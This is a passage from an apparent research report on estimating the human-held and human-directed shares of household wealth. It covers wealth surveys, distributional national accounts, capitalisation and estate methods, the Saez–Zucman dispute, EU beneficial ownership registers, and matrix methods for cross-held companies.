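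Housing is easier to measure. Families know whether they own their home and usually have some idea of its price. Home ownership is also much more widespread than share ownership, so a survey's total depends less on finding a few very rich people. More than 80 percent of households in Lithuania, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia own their main residence. Fewer than half do in Germany and Austria, so survey totals there depend more on assets that surveys measure badly.

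Private businesses are hard to value. A plumber who has never tried to sell her firm can only guess what a buyer would pay for it, however willing she is to answer the survey. Surveys and national accounts also separate a business from its owner differently. The accounts mostly treat a sole trader's business loan as household debt, but the European survey does not record it that way. The network's comparison of financial assets therefore gives no coverage ratio for private businesses, and researchers should allow a wide margin of error when estimating their value.

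Survey totals for debts in the 2023 wave ranged from 40 to 140 percent of what banks and other lenders reported. In one country the ratio rose from 70 to 113 percent between waves. Survey totals can evidently be too high as well as too low, so a survey's total for household wealth is not a strict minimum for what humans own.

Surveys are therefore most useful for estimating the human-held share when the assets are homes, and least useful when they are financial assets, which make up the larger part of what households own in the worked balance sheet. Statisticians can scale the survey answers up to match the national totals, but this assumes that people also own the wealth the survey missed.

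### Questions about control

The surveys also include a few questions relevant to the human-directed share. In the US survey, families who own a private business report whether any of them has an active management role in it. The European survey separates businesses in which a household member is self-employed from "passive" stakes in unlisted companies. Households report the industry, legal form, number of employees and number of household members working there for the first group. For passive stakes, they report only whether they have any and the total value, so the data don't show who runs those companies.

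Someone else may also be making the decisions in trusts and managed accounts. The Federal Reserve reports that 6.0 percent of US families had a trust or managed account in 2022. The proportion of wealth in these arrangements could be quite different, since it depends on how much the families put in them. The survey encourages families to report common investments inside them under the ordinary questions about shares, homes and so on, and 61 percent of families with such an arrangement did this for at least one asset. The totals can therefore combine shares that a trustee picks with shares that a family picks.

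Suppose a household owns a home worth 300,000, a shop worth 200,000 that one member manages, and 100,000 in a managed account. The survey shows that people have a claim to all 600,000. It also gives good reason to think that people direct the home and the shop, but it does not show whether a person, an AI system or both choose the account's investments. If any of these is possible, the human-directed share of the household's capital is between 83 and 100 percent. Adding up these ranges across households would at least show how much wealth the uncertainty affects.

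The US survey also asks where families get information when they borrow or invest. In 2022 they relied most on the internet, personal contacts and professionals. These answers are only about information, and a person who reads about a fund online still decides whether to buy it. Someone who asks a chatbot might well answer "the internet", so that category could hide a shift towards AI advice.

The Financial Health Network, a US nonprofit that studies household finances, has a more direct figure. Its *Financial Health Pulse 2025* (2025) reports that the use of AI chatbots for financial advice rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 7 percent in 2025. Advice from friends, relatives and financial advisers was still more common. The network's *Financial Health Pulse 2025 U.S. Trends Report* (2025) analyses answers from 7,425 households, surveyed from 11 April to 19 May 2025 on a nationally representative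 internet panel at the University of Southern California.

The 7 percent figure does not measure how much capital AI systems direct. Many of these people may have asked about a budget or a loan, and those who asked about investments may have ignored the answer or placed the trades themselves. The figure also counts each person equally, regardless of wealth. The network found that higher-income households were more likely to use new digital tools in general, so users of AI advice may own more than 7 percent of household wealth, even if they let AI systems direct very little of it.

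A survey question about the human-directed share would have to cover both delegation and the value of the assets. An interviewer could ask, "In the past twelve months, did a computer program or AI system buy or sell investments for you without your approving each trade? How much money was in those accounts?" The interviewer could then ask whether the household or a human adviser had reviewed the trades afterwards. Many people would not know the answer for their pension fund or managed account, so researchers would need to check even a good survey against records from the firms that manage the money.

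### Owners outside the sample

An AI system that came to own capital would not appear as an owner in any of these surveys. *Guideline (EU) 2025/333 of the European Central Bank* (2025) describes the European survey as based on national laws that allow the collection of household-level information "by survey from natural persons". Countries choose whom to interview from lists such as population registers, censuses and postal addresses. A company or foundation without human owners is not a household on any of those lists, so higher response rates would not bring it into the survey.

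Comparing the survey with the national accounts would not reveal such an owner either. Suppose the accounts attribute financial assets of 1,000 to households, but 20 of this belongs to an AI-run entity that statisticians have not recognised. If the survey finds 600, it covers 60 percent of the official total. Without the entity's 20, it would cover 61 percent. European coverage ratios range from around 30 to over 80 percent, so nobody would notice a difference of one point. If someone did, they would probably attribute it to rich households refusing to take part.

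Surveys can also miss a loss of control over capital that people still own. If a company's only shareholder leaves every decision to an AI system, she will truthfully report the company as hers, and the survey will rightly count its value as human-held. If the interviewer asks whether she actively manages the company, she will say no. The data will then group it with other companies whose owners don't help run them, most of which presumably have human managers.

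## Matching surveys and tax records to the national totals

Compilers of distributional national accounts reconcile surveys with balance sheets by dividing the balance-sheet total for each kind of asset among groups of households, using surveys, tax records or both. The results give the fullest available picture of wealth inequality, but they are much less useful for measuring people's total wealth because the compilers take that total as given.

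### From survey answers to balance sheets

Compilers who start from a survey first match each question to a line of the household balance sheet. This is easy for deposits but hard for private businesses, because a family reports one value for its whole firm, while the national accounts may split it across buildings, equipment and unlisted shares. The ECB has to estimate breakdowns that the national accounts lack before it can compare housing and business wealth between the two sources.

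A bad match between survey categories and national totals can distort estimates of what other households own. *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality* (Saez and Zucman 2020) gives the example of a hedge fund manager with a $100 million stake in her own fund, which has half its money in bonds and similar assets. The US survey records the whole stake as a business, but the Federal Reserve's national totals at the time still counted the fund's bonds as household bonds. A compiler who matched the categories by name would find too few bonds in the survey and would increase everybody else's bonds to fill the gap.

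The next step is to correct the top of the distribution, where surveys miss the most people. Compilers add fortunes from published rich lists. That still leaves a gap between the richest family in the survey and the poorest one on the list, which statisticians commonly fill with a Pareto distribution. Above some threshold $w_0$, the proportion of households with wealth greater than $w$ is

$$P(W>w)=\left(\frac{w_0}{w}\right)^a$$

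where a smaller $a$ means more very large fortunes. If $w_0$ is 1 million and $a$ is 1.5, then of every 1,000 households with more than 1 million, about 32 have more than 10 million and one has more than 100 million. Real fortunes follow this pattern fairly well. But no interviewer has met the households that the formula adds, and no magazine has named them. The compilers simply assume that they exist and that they are people.

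Compilers then estimate whatever else is missing. The ECB looks for implausible answers about deposits and corrects for under-reporting. Quarterly accounts also cover the long gaps between surveys, so statisticians estimate how the distribution changed between surveys.

Finally, the compilers rescale each kind of asset $k$ by dividing the national total $N_k$ by the corrected survey total $S_k$ and multiplying every household's holding by the result. Suppose two families each have a home worth 300,000, and the second also has 300,000 in shares. If the survey finds all the housing but only 60 percent of the shares, rescaling raises the second family's shares to 500,000 and its part of the two families' combined wealth from 67 to 73 percent. Rescaling therefore tends to increase measured inequality, since rich families own most of the shares and surveys undercount shares.

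The adjustments can be large. The ECB compared total wealth in the European survey's 2016–18 wave with the matching items in the national accounts for 12 countries. The survey total was 51 percent of the national accounts total in Greece, 55 percent in Italy, 96 percent in Ireland, 142 percent in Estonia and 178 percent in Cyprus. A compiler who treated the national accounts as more accurate and rescaled the survey to match them in one step would nearly double the wealth that Greek households reported and cut the Cypriot figure by 44 percent.

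### From income to wealth

Few tax offices record everything people own, but many record what their property earns. The capitalisation method works backwards from that income. If a person receives income $y$ from an asset with a rate of return $r$, her wealth in that asset is

$$W=\frac{y}{r}$$

Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy design* gives the example of a bond that pays $200 a year at an interest rate of 5 percent, which makes it worth $4,000. Researchers can get the $200 from the tax return, but they need another source for the interest rate.

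A small error in the assumed interest rate matters most when rates are low. Suppose a woman reports 60,000 in interest. At a rate of 1 percent, she has an estimated 6 million in interest-bearing assets. At 1.5 percent, she has 4 million, a third less. The same half-point increase from 6 to 6.5 percent lowers the estimate by only about 8 percent, from 1 million to about 923,000.

In the simplest version of the method, researchers assume that everyone earns the same rate of return on a given kind of asset, and they calculate that rate from the national accounts. If rich people earn a higher rate than others, this overstates their wealth. The table shows an invented economy where interest-bearing assets of 1,000 pay interest of 20, half of it to the richest 1 percent.

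| | Interest received | Wealth if everyone earns 2% | Wealth if the rich earn 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 10 | 500 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 500 | 750 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the assumed rate for the rich halves their estimated wealth. Everyone else must then own the other 750 and earn only 1.33 percent on it. The choice of rate therefore greatly changes measured inequality without affecting the total.

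Many assets produce no taxable income. The clearest example is an owner-occupied home, which most countries no longer tax as if it paid rent. Chancel and colleagues therefore recommend a mixed method that estimates such assets from wealth surveys. Researchers sort survey respondents into narrow groups by age, sex, earnings and other wealth. If 70 percent of one group own homes, worth 250,000 on average, the researchers assign homes of that value to 70 percent of the taxpayers in the same group. They do something similar for mortgages, pensions and tax-free savings accounts, so much of the wealth in tax-based accounts comes from survey data.

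The method also depends on tax law. Many countries now tax interest and dividends separately from other income, often at a flat rate, and Chancel and colleagues warn that people's tax returns then often lack details of this income.

### From estates to wealth

The estate multiplier method estimates wealth from inheritance tax records by treating people who die in a given year as a sample of the living. If 2 percent of women aged 70 die in a year, each of their estates represents 50 women of that age. But wealthy people tend to live longer. If only 1 percent of the wealthy women die, each of their estates should count for 100, and a researcher who uses 50 will miss half of that group's wealth.

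Whether it is better to estimate wealth from estates or by capitalising income depends on a country's tax history. France introduced a fairly universal inheritance tax in the late eighteenth century, so researchers there can use estates to follow wealth back to 1800. The US federal estate tax dates from 1916 and covers only the very richest. In Britain, some researchers prefer estates because the income tax files are a poor basis for capitalisation.

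In the United States, capitalisation shows a large rise in the wealth shares of the richest groups in recent decades, while the estate method shows little or none. Chancel and colleagues describe three possible causes: higher investment returns among the rich, their lower death rates, and more tax avoidance or evasion on large estates than on large incomes. Saez and Zucman examined the first two in 2016 and found that they did not fully explain the difference. They concluded that a growing part of large fortunes was probably missing from estate tax returns, for example because it was in trusts.

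Estate data are useful for estimating the human-held share because only people leave estates. An estimate from these data would exclude the property of an AI-run foundation, as long as it was not scaled to the national totals. But trusts also keep wealth out of estate data, so an American researcher who found wealth missing would have good reason to suspect tax planning first.

### The dispute over the richest Americans

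Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman revived the capitalisation method for the United States in 2016. Smith, Zidar and Zwick accept the general approach in *Top Wealth in America* but change how it treats interest, shares and private businesses. Both groups find that wealth is very concentrated and has become more so since the 1980s, but they disagree about the level of concentration, especially for the richest 0.01 percent.

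| Share of US household wealth, 2016 | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | Top 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman, revised series | 36.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| Smith and colleagues, published series | 33.7% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Part of an earlier difference between Saez and Zucman's estimates and those of Smith, Zidar and Zwick arose because the two groups divided by different totals for American wealth. Smith, Zidar and Zwick discussed this in *Response to "Comments on Smith, Zidar, Zwick (2021)"* (2022). Their 2021 draft, also called *Top Wealth in America*, put the top 1 percent's share at 31.5 percent. The published article uses the same totals as Saez and Zucman, so the remaining gap comes from different estimates of who owns the wealth. For the top 0.01 percent, the gap is 2.2 percentage points, or roughly $1.7 trillion.

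The longest argument has been over the interest rate that wealthy people earn. An early draft by Smith, Zidar and Zwick assumed that the people with the most interest income earned the rate on top-rated corporate bonds with at least 20 years to run, which was 3.67 percent in 2016. Saez and Zucman objected that no group of wealthy investors seemed to earn that much. Bill Gates's foundation earned 1.6 percent on its interest-bearing assets that year, and Apple earned 1.7 percent. Tax returns of wealthy people who later died also showed much lower rates. Saez and Zucman use a rate of about 1.5 percent for the wealthiest people in 2016.

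They also saw a flaw in ranking people by interest income. Suppose Anna has 10 million in bonds that pay 1 percent and Ben has 2 million in bonds that pay 8 percent. Ben receives 160,000 in interest and Anna 100,000, so Ben ranks higher, partly because his rate is unusually high. A researcher who applies Ben's 8 percent to Anna will conclude that she has only 1.25 million. Saez and Zucman show mathematically that this mistake makes the estimated wealth shares of the rich too low. Using the average rate of wealthy people makes those shares too high, but by much less.

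For the published article, Smith and colleagues measured interest rates with 3.2 billion tax records that link a source of interest to the person who received it. They found that rich people get much of their interest through private investment partnerships, some of which hold risky debt. The estimated rate was about 1 percent for the bottom 99.9 percent of people and 3.8 percent for the top 0.01 percent.

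The US wealth survey collects data on both interest and assets, so it can be used to estimate the interest rate that the richest families earn. Smith and colleagues point out that earlier studies divided interest by too many assets, including bond funds whose payments count as dividends for tax purposes. Excluding those funds raises the top 0.1 percent's rate in 2016 from 2.3 to 3.9 percent, with a standard error of one percentage point. Saez and Zucman answer that the survey data also leave out some assets that earn interest. In their example, a hedge fund manager receives $750,000 of interest through her fund and $100,000 from $10 million in bank certificates. The survey records all $850,000 of interest but only the $10 million in certificates, which implies a rate of 8.5 percent. Her true rate is 1.4 percent, because most of the interest came from the fund's $50 million in bonds and similar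 assets. Both corrections are sound, but they move the estimated rate in opposite directions. The survey includes only about 300 families from the top 0.1 percent, too few to show which group is right.

*Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination* (Saez and Zucman 2022) replies to the published article by Smith and colleagues and focuses on the partnerships. Smith and colleagues could calculate interest rates only for partnerships whose sole income was interest. Those partnerships had about $100 billion in assets and earned around 6 percent. US hedge funds had about $1 trillion in interest-bearing assets, which Saez and Zucman estimate earned 2 percent. Their estimate uses market rates for each type of asset, not the interest the funds received, but the hedge funds' holdings are so much larger that it is hard to treat the interest-only partnerships as typical.

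Saez and Zucman have more direct evidence on shares. Smith and colleagues estimate a person's shares mainly from dividends, with a small weight on profits from selling shares, but some of the richest Americans own companies that pay no dividends. Anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company must disclose the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Saez and Zucman could compare the method's estimates with the disclosed stakes.

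| Largest individual stakes, 2016, billion dollars | Disclosed value | Value by the dividend-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 60.7 | 5.3 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 53.4 | 1.2 |
| Larry Ellison, Oracle | 44.8 | 23.4 |
| Larry Page, Alphabet | 31.8 | 7.2 |

This weakness affects every estimate that relies on capitalised income, including Saez and Zucman's original series. Their revised series avoids it by setting the wealth of the richest 400 people to the total in *Forbes*. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer an alternative series with the *Forbes* figures, which adds 0.9 percentage points to the top 0.001 percent's share. That closes the gap for this group and nearly half the gap for the top 0.01 percent. So Saez and Zucman have the better case on shares. The interest rate is harder to judge without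 data on what more of the partnerships own.

Private businesses account for much of the rest. Smith and colleagues value them from their profits, sales and assets, which improves on capitalising the owner's income alone. But a rich person may own a holding partnership that owns an oil firm. Saez and Zucman found that the partnership's tax return does not include the oil firm's sales, so the method counts those sales as zero and undervalues the firm by a factor of about 2.2. The method also gives no value to businesses that people own through trusts.

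The dispute doesn't change the total wealth of American households, because both groups divide the same total. It does show how little a tax return can reveal about ownership. Berkshire Hathaway kept its profits, so Buffett's $72 billion stake produced no dividends for him to report. If an AI-run company whose only shareholder was human also kept its profits, she would have the ultimate claim on all of them, but the income tax records might show nothing. A lack of reported income is therefore poor evidence that a company has no human owner.

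### Four sets of accounts

The Federal Reserve, the ECB, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the World Inequality Database all publish wealth distributions that match national totals. They differ in how much they estimate rather than observe.

| Accounts | Main sources | Frequency | Coverage | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Survey of Consumer Finances, Financial Accounts, *Forbes* list | Quarterly | United States | Quarters between three-yearly surveys |
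| ECB | European household survey, national accounts, rich lists | Quarterly | Euro area | Under-reported deposits, missing rich households, quarters between surveys |
| OECD | Household data from each country, national accounts | Experimental collection in early 2025 | 22 countries | Adjustments to match national totals; pensions left out |
| World Inequality Database | Income and estate tax data, surveys, national accounts, rich lists | Annual | All countries from 1980 | Whole distributions for countries with about a quarter of world household wealth |

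The first two are published quarterly, which makes them look more current than they are. The national totals are new each quarter, but information from households arrives only every few years. *ECB publishes new statistics on the distribution of household wealth*, the news site L24's copy of the bank's announcement, reports that the first release showed a 29 percent increase in euro-area household net wealth. A figure like this reflects growth in the national accounts' totals for households.

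The World Inequality Database has the widest coverage and makes the boldest estimates. According to Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues (2025), in *Global wealth inequality on WID.world*, 34 countries have wealth distributions that draw on their own data. Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil are not among them. For the others, the researchers use the fact that countries with unequal incomes usually have unequal wealth too. They rank every country and year by the income share of the top tenth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average of the known wealth distributions:

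$$a_{itp}=\frac{\sum_{j,s}K\left(\frac{q_{it}-q_{js}}{h}\right)a_{jsp}}{\sum_{j,s}K\left(\frac{q_{it}-q_{js}}{h}\right)}$$

Here $a_{itp}$ is the estimated wealth of group $p$ in country $i$ and year $t$, as a share of the country's total, and $a_{jsp}$ is the known share for country $j$ in year $s$. The ranks are $q_{it}$ and $q_{js}$. The bell-shaped function $K$ gives more weight to countries with similar ranks, and $h$, about 0.27, determines how quickly the weight falls as the difference in rank grows. A country with the same rank gets full weight, one whose rank differs by 0.27 gets 61 percent of it, and one whose rank differs by 0.54 gets 14 percent.

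This may be a sensible guess about inequality in Japan, but it contains no information about who owns what there. The database therefore adds nothing to the national balance sheet for estimating the human-held share in a country like Japan.

The database also adjusts its estimates of billionaire wealth to match the *Forbes* list. Before the adjustment, Bajard and colleagues estimated that the world's billionaires had $13.3 trillion in 2024, close to the magazine's $14.2 trillion. The agreement was partly luck, because their estimate for Europe was too low ($1.0 trillion against $3.0 trillion in *Forbes*) and their estimate for East Asia was too high. When they raise a country's billionaire wealth, they subtract the same amount from everyone else in proportion to wealth, so the country's total wealth doesn't change.

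Chan and Dalpozzo (2025) present the first results from the OECD's accounts, the newest of their kind, in *Distribution of household wealth in line with national accounts*. Wealth was far more unequal than income or consumption in the 22 countries covered, and the bottom fifth often owed more than it owned. Housing was the largest asset and made wealth more equal, while financial assets made it less equal. Chan and Dalpozzo leave pensions out of the main results but use the United States to show how much they matter to household wealth and to the top 1 percent's share. Comparing the main results with a national total that includes pension funds would therefore understate the human-held share.

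The G20 Data Gaps Initiative, a programme through which large economies try to fill gaps in their statistics, has asked the OECD's expert group, which started in 2023, to produce annual wealth figures for each tenth of the population by the end of 2026. OECD's *Household distributional results in line with national accounts experimental statistics* describes the group's work on matching household data to balance sheets as foundational, and announces a new collection round in 2026 for the related statistics on income and consumption. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no announcement that countries have met the wealth target. Meeting it would make countries easier to compare, but the new figures would still divide up a total that the national accounts had already fixed.

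### Why the parts always add up

Suppose a survey finds that households hold shares worth 60, while the national accounts attribute 100 to them. The compilers multiply every reported holding by 1.67, so a family that reported 30,000 in shares is recorded as holding 50,000. Suppose also that 10 of the missing 40 belongs to an AI-run entity with no human owners, which the accounts have included with households. People then own only 90, so the multiplier should be 1.5 and the family's recorded holding should be 45,000. The published accounts still show people holding shares worth 100.

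The same thing happens if the entity appears between two surveys. In this example, each survey finds two-thirds of what people own, and the entity buys shares worth 10 from people in between.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that people own | 100 | 90 |
| Shares that the entity owns | 0 | 10 |
| Household shares in the national accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Shares that the survey finds | 66.7 | 60 |
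| Multiplier | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Household shares in the distributional accounts | 100 | 100 |

If people at every level of wealth sold in proportion to what they owned, the shares of the top tenth and the bottom half would not change either. The multiplier would rise, but rich families refusing to answer the survey could also raise it.

Tax records have the same limit once researchers scale them to the national totals. Suppose all shares pay dividends of 3 percent. In year 2, people report dividends of 2.7, but the national accounts show 3 for households because that figure includes the entity's 0.3. If researchers scale the reported dividends up to 3 and divide by 3 percent, they again find that people own 100.

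If the statisticians did recognise the entity and moved it out of the household sector, the distributional accounts would divide the remaining 90 among people, and the groups' percentages would still sum to 100. So the published percentages cannot show a loss to non-human owners, whether or not anyone has noticed it. To detect such a loss, a researcher has to compare the household total with the wealth of the whole economy. This comparison runs into the same estimation problem as before, because American statisticians calculate the household total largely by subtraction.

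The intermediate figures are more useful than the finished accounts. Suppose the national total is 100. People report 60 in interviews, a rich list adds 12 for named people whom the survey excludes, a Pareto distribution adds 10, and the final rescaling adds 18. There is some evidence that people own the first 72, although they may overvalue what they own and magazines may overestimate fortunes. Most of the other 28 probably belongs to people the survey missed, but the calculation would give the same result if it didn't. If compilers published the amount they added at each step, others could see how much of household wealth is only assumed to belong to people.

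Direct records of assets would reduce the need to match estimates to the national totals. Saez and Zucman suggest that tax authorities could collect information on wealth from banks, pension funds and brokers, as Denmark does. Some Latin American countries, including Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, require people who file income tax returns to list their assets and debts. With complete records, a researcher could add up what identified people own without scaling the sum to the national total, and treat the shortfall as untraced wealth. The records would still identify only the registered holder, so researchers would need another source to connect shares or bank accounts in a company's name to a person.

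## Tracing a company to the people who own it

Beneficial ownership registers can link shares or bank accounts held in a company's name to a person, but they are less suited to measuring how much of the company people own, because only people with a large stake or real power meet the legal tests.

In the EU, the tests will change on 10 July 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 begins to apply. Until then, member states follow national laws based on earlier directives, and these laws differ in how they calculate indirect ownership.

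### The tests for ownership and control

Under the regulation, a company's beneficial owners are the natural persons who have an ownership interest in it or control it. An ownership interest means at least 25 percent of the shares, the voting rights or some other stake, such as a right to profits or to what remains after liquidation. To calculate an indirect stake, the company multiplies the percentages along each chain of firms and adds the results for all chains that lead to the same person.

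Suppose Quinn owns 60 percent of a holding company and Petra owns 40 percent. The holding company owns 60 percent of a hotel company, and ten other people own 4 percent each. Quinn's indirect stake in the hotel company is 60 percent of 60 percent, or 36 percent, and Petra's is 24 percent. Only Quinn's stake meets the 25 percent threshold for beneficial ownership, but Petra also qualifies under Article 54, which has a further rule for chains that combine ownership and control. Under that rule, anyone with at least 25 percent of a company that controls another is a beneficial owner of both. The holding company controls the hotel company through its majority, so Petra's 40 percent of the holding company makes her a beneficial owner of the hotel company too.

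If Petra then sells half her shares to Quinn, she drops below 25 percent of the holding company and out of the register.

| | Petra owns 40% of the holding company | Petra owns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's stake in the hotels | 36% | 48% |
| Petra's stake in the hotels | 24% | 12% |
| Ten small shareholders together | 40% | 40% |
| Beneficial owners | Quinn and Petra | Quinn |
| Equity without a named owner | 40% | 52% |

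After the sale, more than half of the hotel company's equity has no named owner, although people own all of it.

Article 54 also covers people who control a company that owns at least 25 percent of another. Someone with 60 percent of a firm that owns 30 percent of a shipyard indirectly owns only 18 percent of the shipyard, but still counts as its beneficial owner. *Managing the Transition into AMLR* (2026), the Euro Banking Association's guide for bank staff, works through several such structures and predicts that the number of registered people will rise significantly.

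Control through ownership requires more than half of the shares or votes at every link in the chain, so a person can control a company while owning little of its value. A woman who owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third, which owns 51 percent of a fourth, controls all four. Her share of the fourth is 0.51⁴, or 6.8 percent. The other 93.2 percent could belong to people, foundations or a foreign state, and a researcher could not tell which from her name in the register.

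People can also control a company without owning any of it. The regulation's examples include the right to appoint or remove most of the board, important vetoes, and the power to decide how the company distributes profits. Informal agreements and family ties may count too. The Euro Banking Association describes a family of five who each own 20 percent of a company. If they might act together, their relationship can amount to control. If the evidence shows that they act independently, the company has no beneficial owner to report, even though people still own 100 percent of it.

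Companies must check for these other forms of control even after finding a large shareholder. Nominees, who hold shares or board seats on someone else's instructions, must tell the company who they act for, and the company must report this to the register.

The same person can count as a beneficial owner under one country's current rules but not under another's. Deloitte Legal explains that German practice requires control at each level of a chain and does not allow ownership percentages to be multiplied along it. Under German rules today, Petra's original 40 percent of the holding company would therefore not make her a beneficial owner of the hotels, unless she had some other means of control. Under the new regulation, she would be one. A researcher who compared German entries from before and after July 2027 could mistake this legal change for an increase in human ownership.

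The original US definition, in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, also had a 25 percent ownership test. But the Treasury's rules counted senior officers, such as the chief executive, as people with "substantial control", so a company had to report them even if it had a known majority owner. The reports did not include the size of anyone's stake, or whether a person was an owner or only a manager. The law also exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including listed companies, banks, and firms with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in annual US sales. So even if the Treasury had not exempted domestic companies in 2025, the US data would have been a poor basis for estimating how much capital people own.

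### Beneficial owners with no claim on the value

EU law identifies the beneficial owners of trusts and foundations by their roles. For a trust, they are the settlors who put property into it, the trustees who manage it, any protectors who oversee the trustees, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control. For a foundation, they are the founders, the members of its management and supervisory bodies, the beneficiaries, and anyone else who controls it. If a trust or foundation controls a company or holds at least 25 percent of it, the company's beneficial owners include all of these people.

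If a charitable foundation with a living founder and six board members owns all of a shipping company, the company's register entry would list those seven people as beneficial owners, though none of them is allowed to keep a dividend or the proceeds of selling a ship. The foundation is an ownerless entity, so the human-held share of the shipping company is zero. Anyone who read "beneficial owner" in its everyday sense would put that share at 100 percent.

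The beneficiaries of a family trust have a claim on its property, so if they are all people, the property is human-held, even if the trustees have yet to decide who gets what. When trustees make this choice, the regulation requires the names of the possible recipients, or a description of them as a class, along with anyone who would receive the property if the trustees failed to choose. Pension schemes need only describe the class of beneficiaries, so a researcher can count their assets as human-held without knowing any member's name.

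Under the separate test for investment funds, beneficial owners are people who hold at least 25 percent of the units, can influence the investment policy, or control the fund in some other way. The register entry for a fund with thousands of small savers may name only people who run it. The savers have the claim on the fund's assets, so the entry is more relevant to the human-directed share than to the human-held share.

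If a company finds no beneficial owner, or seriously doubts that it has found the right one, it must explain this to the register and give the details of its senior managing officials, who run the company day to day. The Euro Banking Association points out that this does not make them beneficial owners. Their names are not evidence that humans own the company, and they don't show whether the managers or an AI system make the decisions. However, under the regulation's preamble, senior officials of associations, trade unions, political parties and churches can count as beneficial owners if they control the organisation.

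The company's explanation for having no beneficial owner is more useful than the managers' names. In November 2025 the European Commission drafted standard formats for register entries, including a list of such reasons. The Cyprus Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ΚΕΒΕ) attached the draft to its circular *Δημόσια Διαβούλευση της Ευρωπαϊκής Επιτροπής* (2026). The right-hand column below lists one way a researcher could treat each reason.

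| Reason in the draft | Treatment when estimating the human-held share |
|---|---|
| Ownership is too dispersed for anyone to qualify | Look for shareholder data, since many owners may be people |
| The entity has no legal owners by definition | Count it as ownerless |
| The beneficial owner has died | Look for heirs |
| The beneficial owner is an unborn descendant | Find out who has the claim in the meantime |
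| The company could not determine the beneficial owner | Count the equity as untraced wealth |

The draft also has separate codes for founders, board members and beneficiaries, which a researcher could use to remove the shipping company's seven "owners" automatically. But many entries will lack these codes for some time. Boffa (2026) reported in October, in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports*, that the new formats will not apply to older entries straight away.

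### Companies that own each other

Multiplying ownership shares along a chain is simple when the chain ends with a person, but in some corporate groups it leads back to an earlier company. For example, company 2 might own 30 percent of company 1, with people owning the other 70 percent. Company 1 might in turn own 20 percent of company 2, with people owning 70 percent and a foundation without owners holding the remaining 10 percent.

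Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the human-held shares of the two companies. Each equals the part people own directly plus the human-held part of whatever the other company owns:

$$h_1=0.7+0.3h_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2=0.7+0.2h_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.94h_1=0.91$, so people ultimately own 96.8 percent of company 1. They own 89.4 percent of company 2.

The same approach works for any number of companies. Put the stakes people own directly in a column $d$, and the stakes between companies in a matrix $A$, where row $i$, column $j$ contains the fraction of company $i$ that company $j$ owns. Then $h=d+Ah$, which rearranges to

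$$h=(I-A)^{-1}d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the two companies,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad d=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}0.968\\0.894\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula adds up the stakes held through chains of every length. For company 1, people own 70 percent directly, 21 percent through company 2, 4.2 percent through a chain that goes to company 2 and back, and so on. The amounts shrink quickly, and the first four add up to 96.5 percent. If $d$ contains the foundation's direct stakes instead, the formula gives the ownerless part, which is 3.2 percent of company 1 and 10.6 percent of company 2. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) uses this method on ownership networks but puts owners in the rows of its matrix, so combining its formulas with the one above requires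 swapping rows and columns.

Combining $h_1$ and $h_2$ into one figure requires weighting each by a value. Suppose each company has 100 in buildings and machines and no debts. Company 1's shares are worth 127.7 because they include its stake in company 2, and company 2's are worth 138.3 because they include its stake in company 1. Together the shares are worth 266, but the buildings and machines are worth only 200, so the right weights are the 100 of physical assets in each company. With these weights, people hold 186.2 out of 200, or 93.1 percent.

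If share prices are available, a shortcut gives the same result. People directly own 70 percent of each company, and 70 percent of 266 is also 186.2. *Economic relativity* (2025) notes that, in general, inverting the matrix is unnecessary when the values of the companies inside a group are known, and keeps inversion as an estimation method for when they are not. National balance sheets use the same shortcut. The matrix is still useful for unlisted companies, which have no share price, and for tracing the claims on a particular firm.

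Loops can also push a person's stake over a legal threshold. If someone directly owns 24 percent of company 1, she also owns a little of it through company 2, so her total stake is 24 percent divided by 0.94, or 25.5 percent. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020), an analysis of company ownership networks, also describes how shareholders' ultimate stakes exceed their direct ones when a company partly owns itself. The EU's instruction to multiply stakes along each chain and add the results suggests that she should register, but the ownership articles do not mention chains that return to the same company.

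The formula is more reliable for measuring ownership than control. Two people can split a company's dividends in proportion to their shares, but a person with 51 percent of the votes may get her way on nearly everything. *The network of global corporate control* (2011) extends the method to control and reports that the basic calculation severely overestimates the power of companies in ownership loops and of the shareholders above them. Using it to estimate the human-directed share without a correction would be unwise.

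### When a group has no outside owner

If two companies wholly own each other, the equations become $h_1=h_2$ and $h_2=h_1$. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies them, and $I-A$ has no inverse. The formula fails because no person, foundation or government outside the pair has a claim on either company. More generally, the formula requires that no group of firms be entirely owned by its own members. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* states this condition and considers it always satisfied in ownership networks.

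Such loops are rare partly because of company law. The UK Companies Act 2006 generally prohibits a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent, so two companies generally can't wholly own each other, since each would be the other's subsidiary. French law prohibits a joint-stock company from owning shares in another company if that company owns more than 10 percent of it, so even the 30 and 20 percent stakes in the example would be illegal there. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, doesn't let a subsidiary vote the shares it owns in its parent.

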